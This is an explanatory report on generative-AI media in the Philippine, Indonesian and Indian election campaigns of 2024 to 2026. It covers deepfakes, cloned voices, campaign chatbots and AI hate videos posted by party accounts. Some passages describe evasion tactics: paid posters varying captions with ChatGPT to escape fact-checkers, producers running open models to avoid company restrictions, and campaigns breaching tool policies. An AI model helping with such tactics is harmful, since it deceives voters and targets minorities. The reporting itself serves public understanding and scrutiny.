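The fullest count of altered media in the midterm campaign comes from Tsek.ph, a coalition of 24 media, university and civil society organisations. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) examined what its members debunked between February 11 and May 10, the campaign period for national posts. It found 35 different claims that relied on altered media, of which 11 were likely deepfakes and 24 were shallowfakes. Ten of the likely deepfakes had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video, so at least eight had both.

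Several of the deepfakes were false endorsements. One animated a photograph that the president's wife, Liza Araneta-Marcos, had posted from Rome, where the couple had attended the Pope's funeral. It showed her dancing in an advertisement for Duterte's Senate candidates, who were her husband's opponents. Another used an invented presenter, made with the video tool Pippit, to support Apollo Quiboloy, a detained religious leader on the Duterte slate. A third fabricated a quarrel between Marcos and Elon Musk over a supposed cryptocurrency platform.

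Other fakes linked left-wing candidates to the country's communist rebels, a practice known as red-tagging. One video showed party-list nominees dancing and labelled them recruiters for the New People's Army. Another showed Representative France Castro and the lawyer Renee Co carrying guns among insurgents. At a workshop in April 2025, a computer professionals' group cited research that found at least 14 Facebook pages devoted to red-tagging, often with AI-generated material, according to the human rights organisation WITNESS.

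Duterte's arrest in March gave forgers another subject. They attributed a speech in Mandarin to his daughter Sara and a statement about the case to the basketball player LeBron James. Most false claims about the arrest needed no AI. *Fake rallies, false quotes* (2025) describes an earlier Tsek.ph tally, from March 19, in which the eight-day-old arrest already accounted for nearly a quarter of the 127 fact checks collected since early February. Some 83% of the deceptive stories about it favoured Duterte. (One video of a supposed pro-Duterte protest later went to Meta's Oversight Board.)

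The last group had little to do with the election. Scammers used the faces and voices of the newsreaders Noli de Castro and Vicky Morales, the businessman Ramon Ang, the health campaigner Willie Ong and Marcos to sell dubious investments and products. Gonzales and Chua worry that seeing newsreaders in fakes will lead people to doubt real news. That is plausible, but counting fakes does not test it.

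Of the 24 shallowfakes, 14 directly targeted campaigns and eight concerned Sara Duterte's impeachment. Three dealt with her father's arrest, three with the feud between the families, and four imitated or altered the work of news organisations. Some clips must fall into more than one group, since these counts total more than 24. The methods were simple, such as adding a new voice-over, cutting footage or editing a screenshot. After the television host Vice Ganda endorsed Senate candidate Benhur Abalos, people re-edited the recording into endorsements of 12 of his competitors. Forgers had little reason to generate footage of a celebrity praising a candidate when genuine footage was already available.

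The study's 35 claims are only those that fact-checkers noticed, thought worth their time and were able to disprove, so the AI share of nearly a third cannot be applied to all the campaign's false content. A clip that stayed in family chats, or circulated in a language that few fact-checkers speak, was less likely to be included. The study counts each claim once, whether a few hundred people saw it or several million, and its figures do not measure what viewers believed. The division between the two types is also partly a judgement, because the study describes the eleven only as likely deepfakes. With only 35 claims in total, reclassifying two of the eleven would lower the AI share by about six percentage points.

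### Students who did not exist

On June 14, 2025, the month after the election, a Facebook page called Ay Grabe posted fake street interviews in which students complained that the effort to remove Sara Duterte was selective justice. The students, their voices and the street were all generated with Google's video generator Veo. Four days earlier, the Senate had convened as an impeachment court and, within hours, sent the case back to the House of Representatives.

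Ay Grabe says in its profile that it presents opinions and news "through the use of AI", and the post carried the hashtag #AI, a Veo watermark and an AI label from Meta, according to Tsek.ph's *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment 'selective justice' is AI-generated*. The Star's *Why Filipinos see politicians as the top source of disinformation* (2025) reported that two of the vice president's allies shared the video anyway on June 15: her brother Sebastian, the mayor of Davao City, and Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who had been police chief during her father's drug war. Dela Rosa wrote that at least the children understood what was happening. His post drew more than 11,000 reactions and 1,200 shares, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Senator Dela Rosa draws flak for sharing AI-generated pro-Duterte video*.

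Within hours, a Facebook page about technology pointed out that the video was AI-generated, and by 9:38 the next morning the Inquirer had published a story about the mockery of the senator. Cabato (2025), in *Dela Rosa ridiculed over AI video on Sara Duterte impeachment*, noted that the hashtag had been there all along. Formal fact checks followed over the next few days. Tsek.ph's *Philippine politicians share AI-generated interviews supporting VP Duterte* reported that one copy on TikTok had more than 590,000 views and that the clip had millions across platforms.

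Being caught harmed the politicians less than one might expect. "Even if it's AI… I agree with the point," dela Rosa said. Sara Duterte saw no problem with sharing an AI video supporting her as long as nobody was making a business of it. The palace's press officer, Claire Castro, accused them of spreading disinformation, Fortune reported. But the other side also used an invented character, an elderly fish seller who scolded senators for jailing poor thieves while protecting a vice president who had stolen millions. That video also had millions of views and a faint Veo watermark, according to Tsek.ph's *AI fakes duel over Sara Duterte impeachment in Philippines*. The video's creator, Bernard Senocip, argued that such characters let people express opinions without attracting criticism. The student video's creator said its lines came from real students.

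These clips impersonated no real person, although many reports called them deepfakes. A correction therefore could not rely on a real student or fish seller denying the interview, the way Marcos could deny having ordered an attack. The videos expressed opinions that plenty of Filipinos held, but fabricated the evidence that ordinary people on the street held them. A second fake of this type, which appeared before the end of the month, showed a crowd of protesters demanding that the Senate president, Francis Escudero, resign for delaying the trial. VERA Files' *Video, photos of protesters calling for Escudero's resignation are AI-generated* (2025) again relied on the Deepfakes Analysis Unit to confirm this.

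### From the arrest to the trial

The best evidence of what has changed since then concerns Rodrigo Duterte's case at the International Criminal Court. *'He's coming home'* (Chua, 2026) analysed 544 fact checks about the case from seven news organisations, published between March 12, 2025 and November 27, 2026. In the weeks after his arrest, forgers mainly used made-up quotations and old footage. Between July and September 2026, 32% of the fact checks dealt with images, audio or video generated or edited with AI.

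Chua's figure is a share of all fact checks, including those of claims made purely in words, while the almost identical 31% in the campaign study is a share of altered media only. Measured Chua's way, the campaign figure would have been much lower, because Tsek.ph already had 127 fact checks by mid-March and there were only eleven likely deepfakes in the whole three months. The studies also cover different subjects and outlets, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but an increase is still the most likely interpretation.

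The stories changed less than the media that carried them. Claims that Duterte was free or on his way home led to 86 fact checks, appeared in every month of the period, and were no more common after court rulings than in quiet weeks. Some people spreading them may have been seeking customers more than votes. VERA Files' *Rodrigo Duterte not traveling back to PH* describes a probably AI-generated homecoming picture whose link led to a shopping site. In June 2026, other pages attracted clicks with an AI image of Marcos being rushed to hospital that fact-checkers had already debunked, according to VERA Files' *Posts of Marcos rushed to hospital as Blue Ribbon hearing starts CLICKBAIT* (2026).

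Forgers also based AI fakes on real events. After a Quezon City court ordered Sara Duterte's arrest for grave threats, a manipulated photograph of her in handcuffs went viral, as VERA Files' *Viral photo of Sara Duterte handcuffed over grave threats arrest is AI-MANIPULATED* (2026) reported in September. Earlier, in May, as the House moved towards her second impeachment, someone turned a photograph Senator Migz Zubiri had given to the press into a video of him saying he was ready to impeach her. Zubiri denied it. The voice was not his and mispronounced Filipino words, according to VERA Files' *Clip of Zubiri, other senators saying they're 'ready to impeach' VP Sara* (2026).

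Some fakes were still easy to recognise. VERA Files' *Photos of Duterte in ICC courtroom AI-generated* pointed out that pictures of Duterte in court showed six judges instead of three and got the court's name wrong on the wall. In July 2026, a video circulated in which Marcos told the ombudsman, the official who prosecutes corruption, to hurry a case against Senator Rodante Marcoleta. The original was labelled "AI Parody", according to VERA Files' *Video of Marcos instructing Remulla to prioritize case vs Marcoleta is AI*, but the timing made it believable because the ombudsman had just announced plunder charges against Marcoleta.

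Older methods remained in use. In October a Facebook page spliced a news report so that Castro, the palace press officer, seemed to call Marcos a drug addict, an accusation also made in the 2024 video (VERA Files' *Claire Castro did NOT badmouth, accuse Marcos of 'fentanyl abuse'* (2026)). The same month, viral posts advertised a "voice recording" of Marcos threatening Escudero, who was presiding over the impeachment trial, to make him jail Sara Duterte. VERA Files' *Posts on 'voice recording' of Marcos threatening Escudero to jail Sara Duterte* (2026) rated them clickbait. On November 25, VERA Files (2026) debunked a graphic that falsely quoted Senator Hontiveros as promising that every Duterte would be out of politics if she won. Invented quotations had been common since the arrest, but the photograph of her in this graphic was AI-generated.

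## How did candidates and their opponents use AI in Indonesia's 2024 election?

The best-known AI image of Indonesia's presidential campaign was an obvious cartoon of a candidate, which his own team put on billboards. Most deepfakes in Philippine politics, by contrast, worked only if people took them for real recordings. Indonesians also shared realistic fakes of politicians scolding one another or speaking languages they do not know. A video of a dead president fell between the cartoon and these fakes, because a party leader published it under his own name but the president had never spoken the words.

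### A general becomes "gemoy"

Prabowo Subianto, then 72, had fought his two earlier campaigns as a fiery nationalist. The army dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses in military operations in East Timor and in the abduction of pro-democracy activists in 1997 and 1998, at the end of Suharto's dictatorship. He has always denied the allegations. For the 2024 election his team presented him as "gemoy", slang for cute and cuddly. *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024* (Prawira, Asy'ari and Alawi, 2026) reports that internet users gave him the nickname and the campaign adopted it.

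Prabowo's team made the cartoon with Midjourney, an American program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Reuters' *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia holds largest election since boom* (2024) describes the doe-eyed image of him appearing on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers across the country. On social media, the chubby-cheeked cartoon made Korean-style finger hearts and cradled Prabowo's cat, Bobby. TikTok posts tagged #Prabowo had about 19 billion views, including views of posts without the cartoon.

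Midjourney's guidelines prohibited using it for political campaigns. The artist Lusi Yulistia and her husband used it to make pictures of Prabowo and his running mate on commission. She acknowledged the restriction and told Reuters that she only used the program to change an original photo "into a certain theme". Neither Midjourney nor the campaign answered Reuters' questions.

Supporters could also make their own pictures with Fotober2.ai, a campaign tool that generated selfies of users with Prabowo and Gibran Rakabuming Raka, for example at a graduation or on a mountain. People used it more than 2.5 million times within six weeks, according to Fulcrum's *How TikTok's Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia's 2024 Election*. TikTok ranks videos more by how people respond to them than by how many followers the poster has, so an ordinary supporter's post could reach many people. It also looked less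 like advertising than a post from the campaign would.

To use the tool, people had to register and give personal information, including contact details. Fulcrum warns that a campaign could use such data for microtargeting, or sending different messages to different groups of voters based on what it knows about them. Fulcrum gives no example of Prabowo's team doing this. The number of people who registered may be lower than the 2.5 million uses, because one person could make several pictures.

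In December 2023 the campaign's volunteer arm launched a second platform, PrabowoGibran.ai, for 15,000 volunteers it called "cyber troops". They used it to track opinion online and find AI-generated art to share. The campaign was open about the platform, unlike the agencies that ran the paid commenting networks in the Philippines. But people who saw the volunteers' posts might not have known that the campaign had supplied them.

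The team was slower to explain a television advertisement that, unlike the cartoon, showed realistic children. Indonesian rules bar children from appearing in political campaigns. In November 2023, The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that the team said the characters were AI-generated. According to Chen's *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*, the team made the statement only after watchdog groups had complained. In the statement, Budisatrio Djiwandono, Prabowo's nephew and party spokesman, said he could understand why some people had thought the children were real.

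### What the three campaigns said about AI

Prabowo's team described its use of AI as innovation. "We need to keep up with technology," his adviser Budiman Sujatmiko told Rayda (2024), in *Indonesia Elections 2024*. The other two candidates were more hesitant about AI in public, but both their campaigns used it.

| Candidate | Stated position | Uses that journalists and researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
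| Prabowo Subianto | AI keeps the campaign innovative | Cartoon, selfie tool, volunteer platform, chatbot |
| Ganjar Pranowo | AI can help a creative campaign, but handmade art is better | Chatbot, pictures of him in fashionable clothes, software that suggested talking points |
| Anies Baswedan | Real conversations are better than AI | WhatsApp chatbot |

Anies's spokesman told Rayda that the candidate preferred not to use AI in his campaign because it was artificial. Yet in January his team had launched a WhatsApp chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to answer questions about his policies. Prawira and colleagues, who analysed 124 items of campaign material and interviewed supporters, conclude that Anies rejected generative AI. That seems accurate for his campaign pictures, which human illustrators drew, but they overlook the chatbot. All three candidates' teams admitted to Rayda that they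 used AI to map target voters and plan strategy, but would not name their tools.

Ganjar came to favor handmade pictures over AI-generated ones during the campaign. His team had used AI-generated pictures to make him look younger, and it ran a chatbot that imitated his way of speaking. Illustrators were protesting on X under the hashtag #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images"), arguing that image generators took artists' work without permission. On January 19, 2024, Ganjar wrote that AI pictures were good but handmade ones were more artful and felt more alive. His team bought one illustrator's drawing and put it on a billboard in Yogyakarta. Prawira and colleagues found that the protest won praise for both Ganjar and Anies and criticism for Prabowo. The protest was mainly about artists' rights and livelihoods and had little to do with whether AI pictures misled voters.

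Prabowo's team withdrew his chatbot soon after launching it in December because it had attributed seven principles, instead of five, to Pancasila, the state ideology.

The consultant Yose Rizal said about 700 legislative candidates had paid for Pemilu.AI, an app that used AI to write speeches and slogans for a particular constituency, drawing on population data, social media and news sites. Reuters could not confirm the sales. The app cost from 29 million rupiah (about $1,800) for a local candidate to 149 million for a national one. Customers chose how they wanted to come across, most often as "humble" and "religious".

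Rizal said the app ran on OpenAI's models, and nine senior campaign staff told Reuters that many of the election's other AI tools did too. OpenAI had banned the use of its technology for political campaigning in January 2024. It said an initial review found "no evidence" that its tools were used in the election, which is hard to reconcile with what Rizal and the campaign staff said.

### A dead president endorses his party

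In early January 2024, a three-minute AI-generated video showed Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for 32 years until 1998 and died in 2008, urging Indonesians to vote for the legislative candidates of Golkar, the party that had been his political vehicle. Erwin Aksa, Golkar's deputy chairman, posted it on Instagram and X, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. By the week of the vote, the video had more than 4.7 million views on X and had spread to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Golkar was backing Prabowo, who had been an officer under Suharto and was once his son-in-law.

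Dara Nasution, a senior digital official at Golkar, told Reuters that the party had created the face in the video with the image generators Midjourney and Leonardo AI. For the voice, it combined software from the cloning company ElevenLabs with its own technology. Reuters also reported that the clips were labelled as AI-generated, but didn't say whether the label was in the picture itself. A label in the post's text would have been lost if people forwarded the clips on WhatsApp.

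The publisher disclosed that this was a deepfake. Critics objected mainly to using a dead man to deliver a political message, and several asked on X what had happened to the party's ethics. The digital Suharto also praised the outgoing president, Joko Widodo, who took office six years after Suharto died. Anton Pratama, a retired officer, told Chen he feared that Suharto's ideology was becoming popular again, not that people would believe Suharto was alive. Golkar called the videos "positive messages". Thai PBS World reported that both Golkar and Prabowo's team defended their AI creations as harmless because they did not attack other candidates. Election law forbids such attacks.

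### Fakes that flattered and fakes that attacked

The first political deepfake that Rayda linked to the election appeared on YouTube in October 2023. It made Widodo appear to speak Mandarin in a speech he had given in English in the United States in 2015. The video soon disappeared from YouTube, but copies spread through messaging services, especially among critics who wanted to portray him as too close to China.

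In November, similar videos showed Prabowo and Anies speaking fluent Arabic, which neither of them can do. The Prabowo video used footage from November 2 of him speaking Indonesian as he opened a symposium at the defence ministry. A TikTok caption said he could speak Arabic "without AI editing", according to Diskominfo Jateng's *09 November 2023 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2023), a daily list of hoaxes from the Central Java government. Whoever wrote the caption evidently expected viewers to suspect AI. Fact-checkers at the newspaper Kompas traced the original footage within a week.

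The fake videos flattered the candidates by showing them speaking fluent Arabic. Most Indonesians are Muslim, and the disinformation researcher Nuurrianti Jalli told The Conversation (2024) that voters may see fluent Arabic as the mark of a good Muslim leader. Rayda reported that the videos led many supporters to believe their candidate had strong Islamic credentials. A candidate has little reason to deny such a video quickly, and his rivals cannot easily complain that it defames them. All three campaigns denied using AI to spread disinformation, and an enthusiastic supporter could have made the clips without their knowledge.

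A fake audio recording attacking Anies appeared in a video in late January 2024. In it, Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party and one of Anies's main backers, seemed to scold him for his low poll numbers and debate performance. Anies's voice answered meekly that he had tried his best. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) surveyed voters about this recording and the Arabic Prabowo video. In *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, they write that the recording was supposedly meant to portray Anies as Paloh's puppet.

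The voices were convincing, but experts noticed unnatural phrasing and word choices that were out of character for both men. Anies told a rally in Yogyakarta on January 23 that people had to be critical because AI could now produce realistic sound and pictures. A denial from him was less useful than it would have been for a public speech, because the recording was presented as a private conversation, which a politician would deny even if it were real. The script also included the fact that Anies was well behind Prabowo in the polls.

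### Can an honest cartoon mislead?

Viewers could already see that the gemoy cartoon was a drawing, so telling them it was fake, the usual remedy for a deepfake, would have changed nothing. Its critics say that it misled people about Prabowo's character. According to Rappler (2024), older Indonesians remembered him for the abuses of the Suharto years, while younger ones knew him as a "cuddly grandpa". In Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jalli and Maria Monica Wihardja argue that such images affect voters' psychology less visibly than deepfakes do, and that their effects are harder to judge. Columbia Political Review's *The Dark Side of Generative AI in Prabowo Subianto's Presidential Campaign* accuses the campaign of rewriting history for people too young to have lived through it.

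Some voters chose him for the image. "I'll vote for him because he's gemoy," a 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters, adding that this was her main reason. A poll in December 2023 found that only 38% of the public knew about the abuse cases. This is weak evidence that the cartoon drew attention away from them, because many people may never have known about events from 25 years earlier.

Defenders of the campaign can argue that politicians have always softened their image and that Prabowo did much of this without AI. Genuine videos showed him dancing and playing with his cat, celebrities endorsed him, and a reworked pop song became his campaign anthem. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had similarly used TikTok in 2022 to play down his family's past. The abductions also still came up in the campaign, despite the cartoon. Prabowo answered a question about them in a televised debate in December 2023, and several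 of the activists who had been detained joined his coalition. Voters also saw him lose his temper in the debates. Online enthusiasm for the cartoon fell sharply afterwards, according to the social media analyst Ismail Fahmi.

The reply is persuasive about the technology. An illustrator could have drawn the same chubby figure, and it would have made the same claim about the man. AI made the pictures quick to produce and let supporters put themselves in them by the million, which is a difference in scale. It does not settle whether the claim was fair, and a voter who knew only the cartoon had a badly incomplete picture of the candidate. (In 2025 the Constitutional Court sided partly with the critics, ruling that candidates may not display images of themselves that they have excessively altered with AI.)

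The cartoon's contribution to the victory is also easy to overstate. The political scientist Marcus Mietzner, who interviewed key figures, emphasises that Widodo mobilised state resources for Prabowo and Gibran. Prawira and colleagues think the AI images may have softened public views of Prabowo's military record, but say this would need support from interviews or social media data.

### After the presidential election

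Clear cases of AI use are harder to find in the regional elections of November 2024, although officials and journalists had warned of deepfakes. In Central Java, a recording circulated in which a voice resembling Widodo's said that if Ahmad Luthfi won the governorship, he would move to Prabowo's cabinet and leave the post to Widodo's youngest son, Kaesang Pangarep. An aide said the voice was not Widodo's, according to Antara's *Rekaman suara mirip Jokowi terkait Ahmad Luthfi dipastikan hoaks*, but Luthfi was already leading in provisional counts. Antara did not say that anyone had used AI, and a human mimic could have made the recording.

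After Prabowo became president, scammers began using deepfakes in which he appeared to offer people financial aid. AFP (2025) found at least 22 TikTok accounts with such videos. One had 7.5 million views, more than the Suharto video had drawn on X. Police arrested two people, but dozens of the videos were still circulating afterwards under the hashtag "Prabowo shares blessings".

More recent cases have not always had political motives either. In August 2026, police in West Java arrested three people from the city of Cimahi over a deepfake of Prabowo and threats against him on Threads, Meta's text-based network. They wanted to make their accounts more popular, according to the news site Liputan6 (*Ini Motif Tiga Warga Cimahi Bikin Deepfake AI dan Ancam Prabowo*, 2026). Later that month Megawati Sukarnoputri, a former president who leads the party that nominated Ganjar, said she was shocked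 to find herself the victim of an AI fabrication (Lestari, *Megawati Curhat Jadi Korban AI*, 2026). By September the election supervisory agency, Bawaslu, was training its staff to deal with deepfakes in the next national election, in 2029, according to Wisesa (*Pemilu 2029 Rawan Deepfake, Bawaslu Bekali Jajaran Pengawasan AI*, 2026).

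## How has the use of AI in Indian campaigns changed since 2024?

In January 2024, the same month Golkar published its Suharto video, a party in Tamil Nadu released a speech in the cloned voice of its late leader. Indian campaigns that year used AI largely to help politicians speak to more voters, in more languages, than they could on their own. Two years later, official party accounts were posting AI videos that attacked opponents and, in the BJP's case, portrayed Muslims as invaders. Parties still make the earlier kinds of content. Nobody measured all these uses the same way in both years, so the change is clearest in who publishes the attacks and what the videos show.

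### Translated speeches and personal calls

Indian parties had tried similar techniques before 2024. According to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, Narendra Modi appeared at rallies in 2014 as a 3-D hologram, and a consultant made a lip-synced video of a BJP politician in two regional languages for Delhi's 2020 election. By 2024, several campaigns were using AI to make candidates appear to speak languages they do not know. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) reports that Modi reached voters outside the Hindi-speaking regions with Bhashini, an AI translation tool.

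Cloned voices also let campaigns change the script for each listener. In Rajasthan, BJP volunteers received WhatsApp videos in which a party leader greeted each of them by name. Software copied the leader's voice and matched his lips to the new words. Parties did the same by phone with the voices of local politicians, making over 50 million such calls in the two months before voting began, according to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology. Many of those calls may have gone unanswered or been cut short. An AI call cost about an eighth as much as one from a human call centre.

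AI-generated videos also showed two dead politicians, M. Karunanidhi and J. Jayalalithaa, supporting present-day candidates. The two were rivals who had each governed Tamil Nadu. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies both speeches generated for dead leaders and translated speeches as "fabrication with consent". The term fits a translation that a living candidate approves, but Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa could not consent to the videos.

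Other people's fakes were plainly meant to deceive. Altered videos showed the Bollywood actors Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan criticising Modi and endorsing Congress. Both actors filed complaints, but by September 2024 Gupta and Mathews had found no official news of either case. While Indians were still voting, another clip used a cloned voice to suggest that Rahul Gandhi was being sworn in as prime minister.

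### What the producers were paid for

The best account of this work is *Generative Propaganda* (2025). Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai in June 2024, as the election ended. They also interviewed 35 people in Taiwan. The Indian group included people who made content, such as consultants, influencers and founders of AI companies, as well as journalists and fact-checkers. Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether viewers can easily see that AI was used and whether the portrayal praises or attacks the politician.

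| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Praises | "Soft fake": Modi's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| Attacks | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": a speech altered to add a controversial statement |

Their definition of "deepfake" is narrower than the usual one, which includes realistic clones authorised by the candidate. Whether a video is praise or an attack can also depend on how its subject takes it. During the 2024 campaign, people used the free service Viggle to make dancing videos of Modi and of Mamata Banerjee, then West Bengal's chief minister. Modi called his "a delight", but police investigated the one of Banerjee and warned the user who posted it of "strict penal action", according to GZERO Media's *Dreams of a dancing Modi*.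 The user kept it online, believing that the police could not trace an anonymous account.

Most producers wanted to change how people saw a candidate, which didn't require anyone to mistake a picture for a photograph. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had deliberately made one image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI-generated. He said people who understood the message did not care whether the picture was real. Prabowo's campaign in Indonesia also used a cartoon that didn't depend on viewers believing it was real.

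Campaign teams also paid for AI-generated religious greetings in a candidate's voice. Consultants used AI to write speeches, run telephone surveys and monitor the media, and some tailored videos to viewers' caste and occupation. Shrivastav's local staff used ChatGPT to translate their languages into broken but usable English, which allowed him, a North Indian, to take on work anywhere in the country.

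Some of this work did rely on deception. Like the comments in Operation High Five, it misled readers about how many people held an opinion, not about what a candidate had said. One influencer explained that people paid to make a hashtag trend now get their captions from ChatGPT, which varies the wording enough to escape fact-checkers' notice. The campaigns still paid people to do the posting, since that labour is cheap in India. Daepp and colleagues call the method "AIPasta", after "copypasta", internet slang for text that people copy and paste.

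Producers had practical reasons to avoid faking an opponent's words. In late 2023 a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna made national news, and Modi spoke out against the technology. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, thought his business was finished and stopped making deepfakes for a while. He later added a visible watermark to his work and publicly pledged with other producers to be open about AI. Balram Vishwakarma, whose marketing firm grew out of a popular Instagram page, said clients would drop him if they caught him doing something "shady". Technical limits mattered less, because a skilled producer could avoid commercial companies' restrictions by running a freely available model.

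Gupta and Mathews mention an AI expert who turned down numerous requests from politicians in 2024. Some wanted fake audio of a rival's gaffes, or a rival's face on explicit images. Others wanted fake videos of their own candidates, so that voters would doubt any genuine footage that came out later. Other people may have accepted the work he refused. Those who agree to talk to researchers, often under their own names, are also likely to be more careful than others in their trade. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly met experts and elites.

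They conclude that legal and reputational risks restrain influencers, parties and others with a name to protect, but not anonymous or foreign accounts. The BJP's conduct in Assam soon posed a serious challenge to this conclusion.

### Attacks under the party's own name

Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, examined 39 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up from seven in 2024. Its staff choose what to check, so the increase partly reflects their priorities. In ten of the 39 cases, parties, politicians or news outlets had presented the material as real. The Aam Aadmi Party, for example, posted a video of a "royal palace" in January 2025 and claimed it was Modi's new residence. In July an Assam minister from the BJP, Jayanta Mallabaruah, shared a clip with faked audio in which the Pakistani politician Bilawal Bhutto Zardari seemed to boast of having people in India's parliament.

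On September 15, 2025, the Assam BJP's official X account posted a 31-second AI video called "Assam without BJP". It showed Muslims crowding the state's tea estates, airport and stadium and men in skull caps chopping beef by the roadside, and ended with a warning that the population would be 90% Muslim. The video targeted Gaurav Gogoi, the leader of Congress in the state. The caption called him "Paaijaan", a taunt linking him to Pakistan and Muslims. Bengali-speaking Muslims have lived in Assam since the late 1800s, but migration from what is now Bangladesh has been a bitter issue there for decades, and the party often treated the whole community as recent arrivals in its posts.

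Alt News (2025) reported that the video had nearly five million views on X. Congress complained to the police three days after it appeared. On October 7 the Supreme Court asked the state party and X to respond to a petition to remove the video, which was gone by October 9. The party did not apologise. Its spokesman, Rupam Goswami, told Northeast Now that the issue "isn't with Muslims, but with illegal immigrants". A state minister, Pijush Hazarika, argued that the real Islamophobes were those who equated the two. But the video identified its "infiltrators" by their beards, caps and burqas, which many Muslim citizens of India also wear.

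This was an obvious fantasy about the future, so it was not a "deepfake" in Daepp and colleagues' sense. They were right that a party publishing under its own name can often persuade people without trying to deceive them. The producers they interviewed worried about arrest, but fear of the law had less effect in Assam than they might have expected. The BJP controlled the state government, and Congress's spokesman there said in 2026 that, as far as he knew, the police had done nothing about his party's complaints.

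Congress also used AI. In September 2025 it published an invented conversation between Modi and his late mother, and the High Court in Patna, the capital of Bihar, ordered the party to take it down. According to Gunjan Dev Sarma's *AI in Assam politics* (2025), a month earlier the Election Commission had called another Congress video, about alleged violations of voters' rights in Bihar, "misleading" and "not real".

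Video had also become much cheaper to make. *Cheap, Fast, Cinematic* (Chowdhury, 2025) describes how BJP supporters could now mass-produce scenes that looked like film. A party that wanted to show a riot or a border crossing no longer needed archive footage or a consultant to stage it.

### Four party accounts compared

*How India's Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech*, a March 2026 investigation by the research group Bellingcat, contains the most careful count of what official party accounts posted. Bellingcat collected the photos and videos that the BJP's branches in Assam and West Bengal published on Facebook, Instagram and X in December 2025, four months before both states voted. It excluded posts with no overt political message, such as holiday greetings, and counted duplicates across platforms once, which left 499 posts. It judged that 194 of these met the United Nations'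 definition of hate speech, which covers discrimination based on religion or national origin, and that 31 of those contained obvious AI imagery.

They also examined the BJP's main rival in each state.

| Party branch | Posts examined | Posts with obvious AI | AI posts judged hateful | AI posts with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BJP, Assam | 202 | 28 | 24 | 0 |
| Congress, Assam | 194 | 41 | 0 | 5 |
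| BJP, West Bengal | 297 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Trinamool Congress, West Bengal | 357 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Congress in Assam used obvious AI more often than the BJP did, in about 21% of its posts compared with 14%, and the parties used it for different purposes. The BJP's AI posts were also about twice as likely to be hateful as its other posts (31 out of 42, compared with 163 out of 457). But the party repeated its message about Muslims in every format, and the 163 posts without obvious AI made up more than four-fifths of the hateful total. Alt News had judged nearly 40 of 100 posts by the Assam BJP communal in early September, a similar share to the 39% that Bellingcat judged hateful across the two states.

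Bellingcat's staff looked for signs such as unnaturally smooth textures and several people with the same face, so they would have missed better-made images. They also decided for themselves what counted as hate speech, and the study covers only one month. During that month, a crowd in Bangladesh beat Dipu Das, a Hindu garment worker, to death for allegedly insulting Islam. The Assam BJP posted a picture of him with the words "Save Hindus". The killing was real, but someone had used AI to add tears to the picture, which made it more upsetting.

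Joyojeet Pal, one of Daepp's co-authors, told Bellingcat that Indian politicians had stopped worrying about whether such visuals look real, because what matters is whether voters already believe the story. Another co-author, the disinformation researcher Bharat Nayak, pointed out that fact-checkers can find the original when a party passes off an old foreign video as new, but an invented scene of men in skull caps has no original, date or place to check.

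Congress's Assam spokesman, Aman Wadud, said it was obvious that some of his party's videos were AI-made and that it did not intend to mislead or attack anyone's dignity. Goswami, for the BJP, denied that his party had posted AI-generated photos of Gogoi, saying "BJP does not stoop so low," but other evidence contradicts him. Bellingcat published two versions of a photograph of Gogoi, who is Hindu: the one he posted in June 2025 and one shared by the BJP that added a beard, a skull cap and a Quran. The Quint's *Assam Polls See Spike in AI Hate Content* reports that on January 7, 2026, the Assam BJP posted an AI video of him wearing a Muslim prayer cap and meeting Pakistan's army chief.

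A month later, on February 7, the branch posted a video that combined real footage of Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, with AI images, so that he seemed to shoot at a picture of two men in skull caps. Bellingcat identified one of them as Gogoi. The captions included "Foreigner-free Assam". The video drew more than a million views within hours before the party deleted it. Goswami said that the party had expelled the person responsible. But on March 12 the chief minister said publicly that the mistake had been leaving out the word "Bangladeshi", which made the post "constitutionally and legally wrong". He said the party would correct the post and publish it again, so the law mainly influenced the party's choice of words.

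### The state campaigns of 2026

In West Bengal the BJP built much of its online campaign around AI videos, several of which Alt News (2026) describes. On March 10 the party's youth wing posted a fairy tale in which Banerjee, as an "Evil Queen", replaces Bengali food, words and clothes with ones presented as Muslim, then flees to Bangladesh. In a video from April 2, Hindu families pray and share food until a mob of men in skull caps sets their homes on fire. The caption referred to real riots in Murshidabad district, but the scenes were AI-generated. On April 10 the party posted a video in which a woman votes for the Trinamool Congress and finds that a hijab has replaced her sari.

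These videos use striking local detail. One sends Goopy and Bagha, characters many Bengalis know from Satyajit Ray's films, to a future Kolkata with signs in Urdu. Another depends on Bengali having two words for water, one associated with Hindus and the other with Muslims. Someone who knew Bengal well evidently wrote the scripts, and software generated the actors and sets.

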